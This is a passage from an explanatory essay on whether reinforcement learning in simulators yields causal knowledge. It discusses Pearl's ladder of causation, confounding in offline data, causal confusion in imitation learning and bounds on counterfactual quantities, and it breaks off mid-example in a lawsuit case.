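# Trial and error in simulation as a source of causal knowledge in reinforcement learning

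## Reinforcement learning, simulators and the three kinds of causal question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It has produced programs that play Go and video games, and engineers use it to train robots. Much of the training happens in simulators, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damage. The process resembles an experiment in that the program acts, gets a result and changes what it does next. Researchers in machine learning, causal inference and the philosophy of science disagree about whether this yields causal knowledge, meaning knowledge of what an action brings about rather than what merely tends to accompany it. They disagree partly because different papers use "causal" and "counterfactual" to mean different things.

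### Agents, rewards and exploration

The learning program is called the agent. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a number. For a driving agent, the state might list the positions and speeds of nearby cars, the actions might be degrees of braking and accelerating, and a collision might give a reward of -100. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The agent often observes only part of the state. For example, the driving agent may be unable to detect ice on the road.

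Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, set out the usual formal version. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the immediate reward. The agent's goal is the largest possible return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

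$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Many algorithms keep an estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. After each trial the algorithm nudges the estimate towards the reward that arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next step. These estimates are the most obvious place to look for causal knowledge in a trained agent. A common yardstick for the agent's success is regret, the shortfall of its results from the best achievable.

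An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could settle on a mediocre one after a few lucky trials. It therefore needs to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn what they do. The simplest method is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability epsilon, say 0.1, and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. On about one step in ten, the choice does not depend on the situation or the agent's past results, much as a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a clinical trial.

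An online agent gathers its own experience by acting. An offline agent takes no actions during training and learns from a fixed set of records that someone else produced, such as a human driver or a hospital's doctors.

### Simulators, written and learned

A simulator is a program that returns the next state and reward for any action. Programmers write some simulators by hand, such as a Go program that contains the rules of the game, or a physics engine that contains equations for masses, joints and contact forces. In others, called learned world models, an algorithm has fitted the rules to recorded data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world and can try out actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture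 brought the idea into reinforcement learning around 1990. A Dyna agent acts in the real environment, fits a model to the results, and uses the model to plan and practise between real steps.

Training inside a learned world model combines features of online and offline learning. The agent chooses its own actions and gets a result for each, as it would online, but the model that generates those results may have been learned entirely from records of other agents' actions.

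A simulator usually represents some part of the world, called the target system, such as a particular robot on a particular floor or a ward full of patients. In Go, the simulator and the target system are the same, since the rules in the program are the rules of the game. For the robot, they differ wherever the friction in the physics engine doesn't match the friction of the floor.

### Structural causal models

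The standard mathematical language for causal questions owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its central object is the structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from exogenous noise. Exogenous noise means the unmodelled circumstances that, together with the action, determine what happens in a particular case. The model also assigns probabilities to the possible values of the noise. The noise is the only source of chance in the model, so once its value is fixed, the equations determine everything else.

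Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an invented medical example that is small enough to follow by hand:

- A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nobody can observe it directly.
- Hypertension appears in 95% of resistant patients and in no one else.
- Doctors give a certain drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest, and depart from this rule one time in ten.
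- With the drug, resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others.

The drug looks excellent in the hospital's records, where 74% of patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. This is because resistance both causes the hypertension for which patients are given the drug and keeps them alive. An unobserved common cause of the action and the outcome, like resistance here, is called a confounder. An analyst could correct for it by comparing patients with the same blood-pressure reading, but only if the data included those readings as well as treatments and outcomes.

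An intervention, written do(a), sets the action to a from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. In the model, this means replacing the equation for the doctors' decision with a constant and leaving all the other equations unchanged. If a health official gives the drug to everyone, 25% survive, compared with 40% if the official withholds it from everyone, so the drug lowers survival on average.

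The same contrast appears in reinforcement learning if treatment is the action and survival is the reward. An offline agent with only the hospital's list of treatments and outcomes would learn to prescribe the drug to everybody. An epsilon-greedy agent that treated the patients itself, without prior information about them, would give the drug without regard to resistance and find survival rates near 25% and 40%. Schulte and Poupart (2024) generalise from such contrasts to the claim in their title, *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*.

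Any reinforcement learning environment fits this mould. Deng and colleagues note that one can always rewrite its transitions as a deterministic function with independent noise, in the form

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the exogenous noise at step $t$. In a hand-written simulator the random-number generator supplies $u_t$. In the world it is the gust of wind or the loose bolt. The rewriting always exists, but it does not follow that anyone knows the function. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, complain that most learned world models fit only $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the pattern in the recorded data, which need not equal $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, do(a_t))$. A world model that an algorithm had fitted to the hospital's treatments and outcomes would report 74% survival to any agent that "gave"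 the drug inside it.

### Three levels, and a division of the third

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he and Dana Mackenzie called the ladder of causation. Association is about what one can expect on seeing something, intervention is about what will happen if one does something, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened had one acted differently. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, illustrates the second and third levels with aspirin. "What if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is a question about intervention, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question.

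Schulte and Poupart divide the counterfactual level into two kinds of query, a distinction that matters a good deal for simulators. A what-if query concerns what an action would lead to in a given state, without considering the actual outcome, while a hindsight counterfactual concerns what another action would have led to, given the actual outcome. In their sports example, "What if I had taken a shot instead of making a pass?" is a what-if query, and it becomes a hindsight counterfactual when the player adds "I failed to score".

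The drug example shows how much the answers can differ. Only resistant patients survive the drug, so the survival rate with the drug is always the share of resistant patients in the group, and each kind of question is about a different group.

| Kind of question | With aspirin | Group in the drug example | Survival with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do headaches pass more often among people who take aspirin? | Patients who took the drug | 74% |
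| Intervention | If I take an aspirin now, will my headache pass? | All patients | 25% |
| What-if query | I took no aspirin. Would one have been likely to help? | Patients who went without | 5% |
| Hindsight counterfactual | I took no aspirin and the headache lasted all day. Would one have stopped it? | Patients who went without and died | 2% |

Bareinboim and colleagues report all of these figures except the what-if figure. That one follows from their equations, in which 71% of all patients go untreated and untreated resistant patients make up 3.5% of the total. The what-if figure is far below 25% because a patient whom the doctors left untreated probably had no hypertension, and so probably had no resistance. Knowing that the patient died lowers the figure further, because untreated resistant patients die less often than other untreated patients. For patients who went without the drug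 and lived, the hindsight answer is 11%, so about nine in ten of them would have died if they had taken it. The doctors were choosing rather well, but treating everyone would be disastrous.

The vocabulary can be confusing because Pearl's own tables use "What if?" for intervention. The overlap is understandable, since a what-if query and a question about intervention have the same answer when the choice of action carries no hidden information, as with a coin toss. Only the hindsight counterfactual requires taking the actual outcome into account.

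The chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues places reinforcement learning at the level of intervention and includes a proof that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. The usual formal description of an environment, by transition probabilities and rewards, has the same limit. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that it describes the environment at a single level, either association or intervention, whereas a full structural causal model determines the answers at all three levels.

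### Two senses of "counterfactual exploration"

Writers on simulation often call what an agent does in a simulator counterfactual exploration, and they use the term in two senses. In the loose sense, the agent tries actions in the simulator that nobody took in the world. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, starts from a recorded history, samples candidate action sequences, and runs each one forward in a learned world model. The paper calls the results counterfactual rollouts. They use no later observations from the real episode, so any chance events later in that episode don't affect them.

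Yu and Inamura define counterfactual exploration in the strict sense, as asking what another action would have done under the same exogenous noise. Their procedure begins with an observed transition from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ under action $a_t$. From this the model infers a value $\hat{u}_t$ for the noise, a step that the causal literature calls abduction. It then computes the outcome of a different action $a'$ with the same noise, $f(s_t, a', \hat{u}_t)$. Putting the original action back in should return the outcome that occurred, and the training objective penalises any mismatch. Yu and Inamura propose a framework and report no experiments. Their usage is also inconsistent, since a later passage defines "counterfactuality" by the distribution $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, do(a'))$, which leaves out the actual outcome and so fits the loose sense.

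*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a boat that a hidden current pushes off course. Suppose the boat steers straight for a buoy and ends up three metres to the left. Loose exploration restarts the simulated boat, steers it further right, and draws a new current from the range the model allows. Strict exploration calculates the current's strength from the three-metre miss, keeps it fixed, and computes where the boat would have ended up on that occasion if it had steered further right.

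A planner choosing a heading for tomorrow, when the current will be different, needs the loose kind of counterfactual. Deciding whether today's miss was due to bad steering or bad luck takes the strict kind. The strict kind is also useful in training. *Look Back* (2026) conditions its predictions about alternative actions on the observed episode to better judge which actions deserve credit for a result. A simulator can be very good at the loose kind, and an author who then writes that the agent "explores counterfactuals" is not making a claim about hindsight.

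### Three questions to keep apart

Whether trial and error in simulation gives causal knowledge depends on the answers to three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Whether the estimate is causal depends on how the actions in the data were chosen. Both 74% and 25% are survival rates with the same drug in the same hospital, but one is an association and the other is the effect of an intervention. A reader can't tell which is which from the numbers alone.

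An agent that pushes a simulated cart ten thousand times can estimate very precisely what pushing does to that cart, but the estimate describes the simulator. A real cart will behave the same way only to the extent that the simulator matches it, and more pushing in the simulator does not test that match.

An agent may not hold the causal knowledge from its training in a form it can use. A trained policy may brake at the right moments because braking prevented collisions during training. The same network may be unable to predict what braking would do in a task with a different goal, or to work out whether braking prevented a particular accident. An engineer reading the training logs might easily find causal information that is unavailable to the agent that produced them.

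## The view that acting and observing the result is enough

An agent that tries an action and records what follows seems to be doing what an experimenter does. Schulte and Poupart believe that many reinforcement learning researchers already regard their estimates as causal for this reason, and they try to prove this intuition for online learning. If an agent learns from its own actions, they claim, then $P(\text{outcome} \mid a)$ equals $P(\text{outcome} \mid do(a))$. The agent can estimate the left-hand side by counting how often each outcome followed action $a$. The right-hand side is the effect of setting the action from outside. The agent would therefore need no causal diagram or special algorithm to estimate that effect.

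Part of the argument rests on time order. If an action and a reward are correlated, the action may cause the reward, the reward may cause the action, or a confounder may cause both. Rewards come after actions, so a reward can't cause the action before it. Confounding is then the only alternative to the action causing the reward, and Schulte and Poupart argue that an online agent has no confounders.

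### From acting to causal estimates

The argument starts from the difference between the policy that produces the data and the policy the agent is learning. An epsilon-greedy agent sometimes acts at random to produce its data, but the policy it is learning always picks the action that looks best. Both policies still choose on the basis of the same observations, which Schulte and Poupart call observation-equivalence. This holds whenever an agent generates its own data, even if it reuses old experience after its policy has changed, because the agent had the same sensors under every earlier version of the policy.

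So the learner has access to everything that influenced its choice of action. A program's interface fixes its inputs, so nothing outside those inputs and its memory of past inputs can affect what it does. Schulte and Poupart call this action sufficiency, meaning that all causes of the action are among the observed variables. They allow one exception, a random-number generator that affects only the action. People may be less aware than programs of what influences their choices. For example, a gambler may not realize that being drunk is affecting their choice of bet. This case matters for the view that experiments cannot show what would have happened.

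The last step is a lemma. Let $A$ be the action, $Y$ any outcome, and $X$ a set of observed variables that includes every direct cause of $A$. Then

$$P(Y \mid X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y \mid X = x, A = a).$$

To see why this holds, consider how a causal model assigns a probability to one complete course of events. It multiplies one factor per variable, each giving the probability of that variable's value in light of its direct causes. The factor for the action is the probability that the agent chooses $a$ given the causes of its choice. An intervention deletes this factor and leaves all the others alone. Writing $u$ for everything other than $x$, $y$ and the action, this gives

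$$P(x, y, u, a) = P_{do(a)}(x, y, u) \cdot P(a \mid \text{causes of } A).$$

The probability of $y$ given $x$ and $a$ is the total for the cases with $x$, $y$ and $a$, divided by the total for all cases with $x$ and $a$. Since $x$ includes every cause of the action, the extra factor is the same in all of these cases and cancels. If $x$ left out one of the causes, the factor would vary from case to case, and this confounder would distort the estimate by giving too much weight to the cases in which the agent was inclined to choose $a$.

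If the probabilities of the next reward and the next state are causal, then so is the long-run estimate $Q(s, a)$, which an algorithm builds up from them one step at a time. What-if queries also reduce to conditional probabilities, because under action sufficiency the action the agent actually took gives no further information about the outcome of the alternative. This is not true of hindsight counterfactuals, even in online learning.

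Learning online is sufficient for gaining causal knowledge but not necessary. Schulte and Poupart also include cases where everything is visible to everyone. Their example is AlphaGo, a Go program first trained on records of games between human masters. The whole position is visible on a Go board, so the program had the same information about it as the masters. Their view seems right for the effect of a move on the position. It is less clear for the effect of a move on who wins, because a master's strength is not visible on the board and affects both the choice of move and the quality of later ones.

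### The athlete and the coach

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the argument with an invented hockey example. Three things are each true half the time, independently of one another: the player is healthy, the player is close to the goal, and the goalie is healthy. The player shoots whenever healthy and close, and never otherwise. A shot scores if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is not healthy. (The scoring formula displayed in the paper omits the player's health, but the text and the results require it.)

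The athlete learns online and knows their own health. When the athlete is healthy and close and chooses to shoot, half the shots score, because the goalie is unhealthy half the time. If someone instead made the athlete shoot when healthy and close, half the shots would also score, so observation and intervention give the same probability of 1/2, as the lemma requires.

The coach learns from match data that record the player's position but not their health. Shots from close range score half the time in these data, so the coach's observed figure is also 1/2. But every player who took such a shot was healthy. If the coach ordered players to shoot whenever they were close, half of them would be injured and would miss:

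$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The same mistake affects the coach's evaluation of a whole policy. Suppose the coach considers telling players to shoot half the time when they are close, and a team whose player holds back keeps its position half the time. With the observed figure, the value $V$ of being close to the goal satisfies $V = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4}V$, so the coach expects a third of a goal per attack. With the figure for intervention, it satisfies $V = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4}V$, so the true expectation is a sixth. Watching more matches would not correct the error and would make the coach more confident in the wrong value.

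In the journal version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) restate the condition in a form that is easier to apply. The test is whether the learner could itself carry out the policy that generated the data. The athlete can follow the rule "shoot when healthy and close", but the coach can't, because the coach never knows when it applies.

### Exploration as a randomised trial

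Random exploration is the part of reinforcement learning most like a clinical trial. Bareinboim and colleagues recount that the statistician Ronald Fisher took up randomisation because farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look better than it was. Assigning pesticide to plots at random broke the link between treatment and soil. They then write the randomised trial as a reinforcement learning algorithm that picks actions at random for a fixed number of episodes, then commits to the action with the best average result. They also prove a lemma, much like Schulte and Poupart's, that when an agent deploys its own policy, that policy replaces whatever used to determine the action and so removes any confounding.

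An agent can satisfy the condition without choosing at random. The upper confidence bound algorithm, which Bareinboim and colleagues also discuss, adds a bonus to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. This algorithm satisfies the condition because its choice depends only on past results that the agent has on record. Clinical trials need randomization because nobody can list everything that influences a doctor's choice, whereas a program's designer can list everything that influences the program's choice.

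However, agents and clinical researchers use trials for different purposes. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between two actions over 5,000 episodes, with average rewards that differed by 0.1. Exploring at random for 500 episodes gave lower regret than exploring for 100 or 900. A researcher who wanted to measure the difference precisely would have randomised throughout. An agent that maximises reward stops trying the action that appears worse, or tries it less and less often, so its estimate for that action stays rough.

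One can go further and treat reinforcement learning as a general method of causal inference. In the earlier drug example, a model fitted to the hospital's list of treatments and outcomes would recommend the drug. If someone then gave the drug to a random half of the new patients and refitted the model to the results, the new model would advise against it. Repeating this cycle of fitting, recommending and testing removes false causal beliefs until the model's predictions match what happens when people act on them. Technology companies run a manual version of the cycle when they show a new feature to a random half of their users. On this view, an agent's understanding of its environment should be judged by its ability to control it.

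The cycle corrects errors about the interventions it tries, which is often what matters in practice. But correct causal estimates don't guarantee good decisions. In the example, an agent that could not see patients' blood pressure would end up with an unconfounded policy of withholding the drug from everyone, and 40% would survive. The doctors' policy was confounded but saved more patients, about 44%, because they could see blood pressure.

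Gonzalez-Soto and Espina (2019) argue in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem* that the languages of reinforcement learning and causal modelling should not be confused, because their underlying mathematics differs. Schulte and Poupart acknowledge differences, such as that reinforcement learning maximises a reward while causal models predict a response, but they find a close match between the terms: an action corresponds to a treatment, a reward to a response, and an update of the agent's beliefs about hidden variables to abduction. This correspondence seems to be enough for the narrow question of whether an estimate describes the effect of an action.

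### Actions the agent has never tried

The lemma equates two probabilities, one of which is undefined if the agent never takes action $a$ in situation $x$. In the hockey example, the athlete never shoots while injured, so the zero in the coach's calculation comes from the example's equations and not from any shot a player took.

The omission in the paper's displayed formula shows how much this matters. If the formula were correct as printed, injured players would score as often as healthy ones. The match records would be identical, since only healthy players shoot, but the effect of ordering a close player to shoot would be 1/2 instead of 1/4. Schulte and Poupart use this formula for a second version of the example, in which health doesn't affect scoring, and get 1/2. An athlete with full knowledge of their own health and a lifetime of experience could not find out which version was true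 without shooting while injured, though a few random shots in that state would be enough.

The missing condition, which statisticians call positivity, is that every action must have some chance of occurring in every situation. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a standard method for evaluating a new policy from old data that depends on this condition. The method multiplies each recorded result by the probability that the new policy would choose the action, divided by the probability that the old policy chose it. For an action that the old policy never chose, this means dividing by zero. A neural network will still output a value for such an action, but the value is an extrapolation from other cases, which the lemma does not justify.

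Epsilon-greedy exploration ensures positivity only in the states the agent reaches. A driving agent that has learned to stay well away from cliffs will rarely reach the edge of one, so it will learn little about how the brakes work there. Simulators help a great deal because an engineer can start the car at the edge as often as necessary and crashes do no damage, although the simulated edge may not behave like a real one.

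### Records of other agents' choices

Offline learners are in the coach's position whenever the people who produced the data saw more than the data contain. Schulte and Poupart take an example from earlier work on imitation. Human drivers brake partly because they see the tail lights of the car ahead, but the learner has only drone footage that shows where the cars are, not whether their lights are on. Drivers brake most when the car in front is slowing down, which is also when collisions are likely, so braking could look more dangerous in such data than it is.

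The error can be large. In a small example with two actions, Bareinboim and colleagues apply two standard methods for learning from recorded data and get an expected reward of 0 for an action whose true value is 0.4. In another example with two states, the policy that looks best in the recorded data is the exact reverse of the best policy.

More data would not help in either case. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that when confounding is possible, any environment has a counterpart that would produce the same records but respond differently to intervention. The learner also cannot detect the problem by checking the usual reinforcement learning assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, because the records can satisfy that assumption perfectly and still be misleading. A world model fitted to such records has the same problem, however freely an agent acts inside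 it.

Confounded records can still be useful. Even when they leave out the confounder, they may limit how large the effect of an action can be. Schulte and Poupart describe a method by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim that calculates such limits from recorded data and passes them to an online agent, which then explores only within those limits. The agent learns faster than it would from its own trials alone. Watching others also provides information that acting doesn't. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from an agent's own interventions do not determine how other agents in the same environment would behave.

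### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Imitation learning has a different problem, which can arise even when the learner sees everything the expert saw. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from the expert's observations, and then takes the action it predicts. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the road and the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light alone, but it drives badly because it brakes only after the light comes on. The same network trained with the dashboard masked has to predict braking from pedestrians instead, and drives well.

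Sharing the expert's observations does not protect the imitator, because Schulte and Poupart's lemma is about what follows from an action and the confusion here is about what caused the expert's action. Schulte and Poupart suggest removing from the imitator's input anything that the action affects. They also propose a new objective for imitation: matching what the expert would do if somebody set the situation from outside. Switching on a brake light by hand doesn't make a driver brake, so relying on the light would not help an imitator meet this objective.

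De Haan and colleagues tested for the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. The networks that received it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance as those without it, or never reached it, even though extra information should do no harm. In Pong, the network with the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

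Results that Wang and colleagues published on driving in a realistic video game show the same pattern. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But when the network that saw the path drove the car, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

To fix this, they let the learner intervene. They masked random subsets of the inputs during training, so that one network learned to act under every hypothesis about which inputs matter. To choose one, they either asked the expert about the situations where the hypotheses disagreed most, or ran the resulting policies in the environment and compared the rewards. Running the policies is ordinary trial and error, and it works because a car that waits for the brake light earns a poor reward. To that extent, the result supports the view that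 acting is enough, because acting cleared up a confusion that arose in learners that only watched.

Later researchers looked for remedies that need less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the special case in which the imitator repeats the expert's previous action, and offers a method that works from recordings alone. It also criticises the 2019 experiments as simplified because the misleading variable was added by hand. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither an expert to question nor a reward. They vary the state in which an episode begins and use the results to decide which inputs to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks an input that influenced the expert.

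The problem persists. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a standing hazard of imitation learning. Researchers have mostly fixed it one case at a time, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes transfers to another case. Some dispute that the problem is causal and attribute it to covariate shift, in which the imitator's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the demonstrations.

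Guo and colleagues add a case in which a small network learns to correct a large robot model from the moments when a human operator takes over. The natural training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action, and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few examples. Guo and colleagues prove that the task is then equivalent to plain behavioural cloning, however much data there is. They therefore withhold the large model's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, the resulting system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

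### Variables the agent cannot set

Even an agent that tries every action available to it learns only the effects of its own actions. Suppose an agent can see a barometer and choose whether to take an umbrella. It will learn, correctly, that storms tend to follow when the needle falls and that an umbrella is worth carrying on those days. But the agent can't move the needle, so its experience is consistent with the needle causing the storms. If it could push the needle down on fine days, it would see that this didn't bring storms.

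This is consistent with the lemma, which covers only the action variable. In a causal model, one can define an intervention on any variable. Schulte and Poupart note that it makes sense in their hockey example to ask about the effect of injuring the player or moving the player away from the goal, as well as the effect of a shot. In reinforcement learning, the agent sets only its action and observes all the other variables.

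For similar reasons, an agent can know that an action leads to a certain state without knowing how. A robot might press a button and see a lamp light up and a door open. The button may switch on the lamp, whose light triggers a sensor that opens the door, or it may be wired to the lamp and the door separately. In both cases, the robot sees the lamp and the door respond when, and only when, it presses the button, so its estimates of what pressing does will be the same and correct. But if the bulb burns out, pressing the button will open the door only in the second case.

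If the lamp sometimes failed at random, the robot could check whether the door failed on the same occasions. That would be a hint but not conclusive, because a loose wire could cause both failures. To find out, the robot has to control the light independently of the button, for instance by covering the lamp or shining a torch at the sensor.

Knowing the mechanism matters when a part breaks or the agent acquires a new way to act. If its environment and available actions never change, the agent can choose well without that knowledge. Schulte and Poupart suggest that an agent's exploration could include experiments to work out how the state variables affect one another, and they describe learning a causal diagram of these effects from the agent's own online data as a new research topic. Hand-written simulators would be a convenient place to try this, because the program could let the agent overwrite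 any variable. Engineers who train robots usually have a reason not to allow that, because they want the agent to practise with the actions the real robot will have.

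## The view that experiments cannot say what would have happened

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) accepts that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with the things around them, and that planning programs learn them by trying out the actions open to them. But he argues that experimental results alone never answer a question that looks back on an actual outcome, because nobody can repeat the experiment without the drug on people who already received it. A control group shows how untreated people fare on average, but not how these particular people would have fared without the drug, and a larger control group only makes the average more precise.

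Courts often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Pearl's example is the rule in civil cases that a defendant is responsible for an injury if it probably would not have occurred without the defendant's action. A reinforcement learning agent faces a similar question when it loses a game and has to work out whether its last move caused the loss.

### Two models that no trial can tell apart

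Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1, and on each trial a fair coin $U$, which the agent can't see, lands on 0 or 1. An outcome of $Y = 1$ is a success. There are two candidate models of how the outcome arises:

- Model A: $Y = U$, whatever the agent does.
- Model B: $Y = U \oplus a$, which means that the outcome equals the coin after action 0 and is the opposite of the coin after action 1.

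In model A, each action succeeds when the coin lands on 1. In model B, action 0 succeeds when it lands on 1 and action 1 succeeds when it lands on 0. The coin is fair, so in both models

$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(a = 0)) = P(Y = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Since the agent acts without seeing the coin, and each trial has a fresh toss, any sequence of actions and outcomes is exactly as probable under A as under B, so even a million trials would not favour either model. But changing the action never changes the outcome in A and always changes it in B. If the agent has just taken action 1 and failed, action 0 would also have failed under A but would have succeeded under B. Bareinboim and colleagues use nearly the same pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment caused the death.

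An agent that only maximizes reward doesn't need to know which model is correct, since both actions have the same expected reward under either one. But without knowing, it can't tell whether a bad outcome came from a mistake or from bad luck.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The coin example is contrived, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense, experiments usually fail to settle counterfactuals in real cases too. Their causal hierarchy theorem rests on a definition of when one level of causal question "collapses" to a lower one. The counterfactual level collapses to the level of intervention for a model $M$ if every model that agrees with $M$ on the results of all interventions also agrees with it on all counterfactuals. An analyst could then work out the counterfactuals from any model that fitted the experiments. Collapse from intervention to association has the same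 definition one level down.

The theorem covers models that share a finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many values, and have no causal loops. Models that agree on every counterfactual are grouped into one class, and each class corresponds to a point in a region of finite-dimensional space. The theorem is that the points where any level collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, so they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have zero probability of being one that collapses.

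The proof for the counterfactual level applies the coin trick on a small scale. In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues take two groups of resistant patients, each 0.5% of the population. One group would live with hypertension and die without it, and the other would do the reverse. They replace these with a group who would live either way and a group who would die either way. The swap changes no record and no result of any possible experiment on the three observed variables (hypertension, treatment and survival), but the share of patients who would survive with or without hypertension rises by half a percentage point. Almost any model with some randomness allows a similar swap.

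The word "almost" matters because the theorem has exceptions. If the outcome always copies the action, anyone who has learned this from experiments also knows what the other action would have led to. Such models have measure zero among all mathematically possible models, but people build deterministic systems on purpose. In Go, the position after a move depends only on the previous position and the move itself, so the rules determine what position any other move would have produced. The theorem is more worrying for a robot on a slippery floor, where the same action can have different outcomes.

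Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that counterfactuals cannot be inferred, since much of causal inference combines data from a lower level with assumptions about the model. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) examines which individual counterfactual queries can be answered from the results of all possible interventions.

### How much a trial leaves open

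Experiments do at least set limits on the counterfactuals. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), a paper from 2000 that went online later, derives these limits for three quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a case that succeeded with the action would have failed without it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a case that failed without the action would have succeeded with it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the chance that a case would succeed with the action and fail without it.

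Sorting all cases into four types by how they would respond to each action shows where the limits come from. For the coin, "with the action" means action 1 and "without" means action 0. The shares for the drug example follow from its equations.

| Type of case | Coin, model A | Coin, model B | Drug example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 50% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Fails either way | 50% | 0% | 52.5% |
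| Succeeds only with the action (PNS) | 0% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Succeeds only without the action | 0% | 50% | 22.5% |
| **Success rate with the action** | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| **Success rate without the action** | 50% | 50% | 40% |

A trial reveals only the last two rows. The success rate with the action is the sum of the first and third rows, and the success rate without it is the sum of the first and fourth. The PNS therefore can't exceed the success rate with the action, or the failure rate without it. It must also be at least as large as the difference between the two success rates. Writing $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for the outcomes with and without the action, this gives

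$$\max\{0,\; P(Y_1 = 1) - P(Y_0 = 1)\} \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min\{P(Y_1 = 1),\; P(Y_0 = 0)\}.$$

For the coin, the limits are 0 and 1/2. Model A is at the lower limit and model B is at the upper, so the trial leaves the whole range open. Tian and Pearl show that limits of this kind are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without further data or assumptions.

The limits are much tighter when an action has a strong effect. Suppose an agent that knows all the causes of its own choices succeeds 90% of the time with an action and 10% of the time without it. Tian and Pearl's formula then implies that at least eight in nine of the successes with the action would have been failures without it. For the coin, the same formula allows any proportion from none to all. So Pearl's objection is strongest where chance plays a large part and the actions have similar average results.

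### Closing the gap with assumptions, sensors and records

An analyst can narrow the range by assuming that the action never does harm, which rules out the fourth type of case. The PNS is then exactly the difference between the two success rates. In the coin example that difference is zero, so the assumption selects model A, but the trial provides no evidence for this choice. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which compares possible additions to an analyst's data, classes "no harm" as an assumption rather than an experiment, because no trial can measure the share of cases that the action would harm. A trial can sometimes refute the assumption, as in the drug example, where the drug lowers survival overall and so must harm someone.

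Measuring more about each case before acting also helps. According to *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026), Kuroki and Cai calculated the limits separately for different kinds of patient in a breast-cancer study of 192 people and then averaged them. This lowered the upper limit on the PNS from 23.7% to 16.8%. In the coin example, the agent needs to see the coin more than it needs extra trials. A sensor that showed the coin before each trial would reveal which model is true, because when the coin showed 1, action 1 would succeed under model A and fail under model B.

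Records of what people chose for themselves can also help, which is surprising because the same kind of confounded data misled the learners in the hospital and hockey examples. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the manufacturer says the drug makes little difference. In records of people who made their own choice, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't take it.

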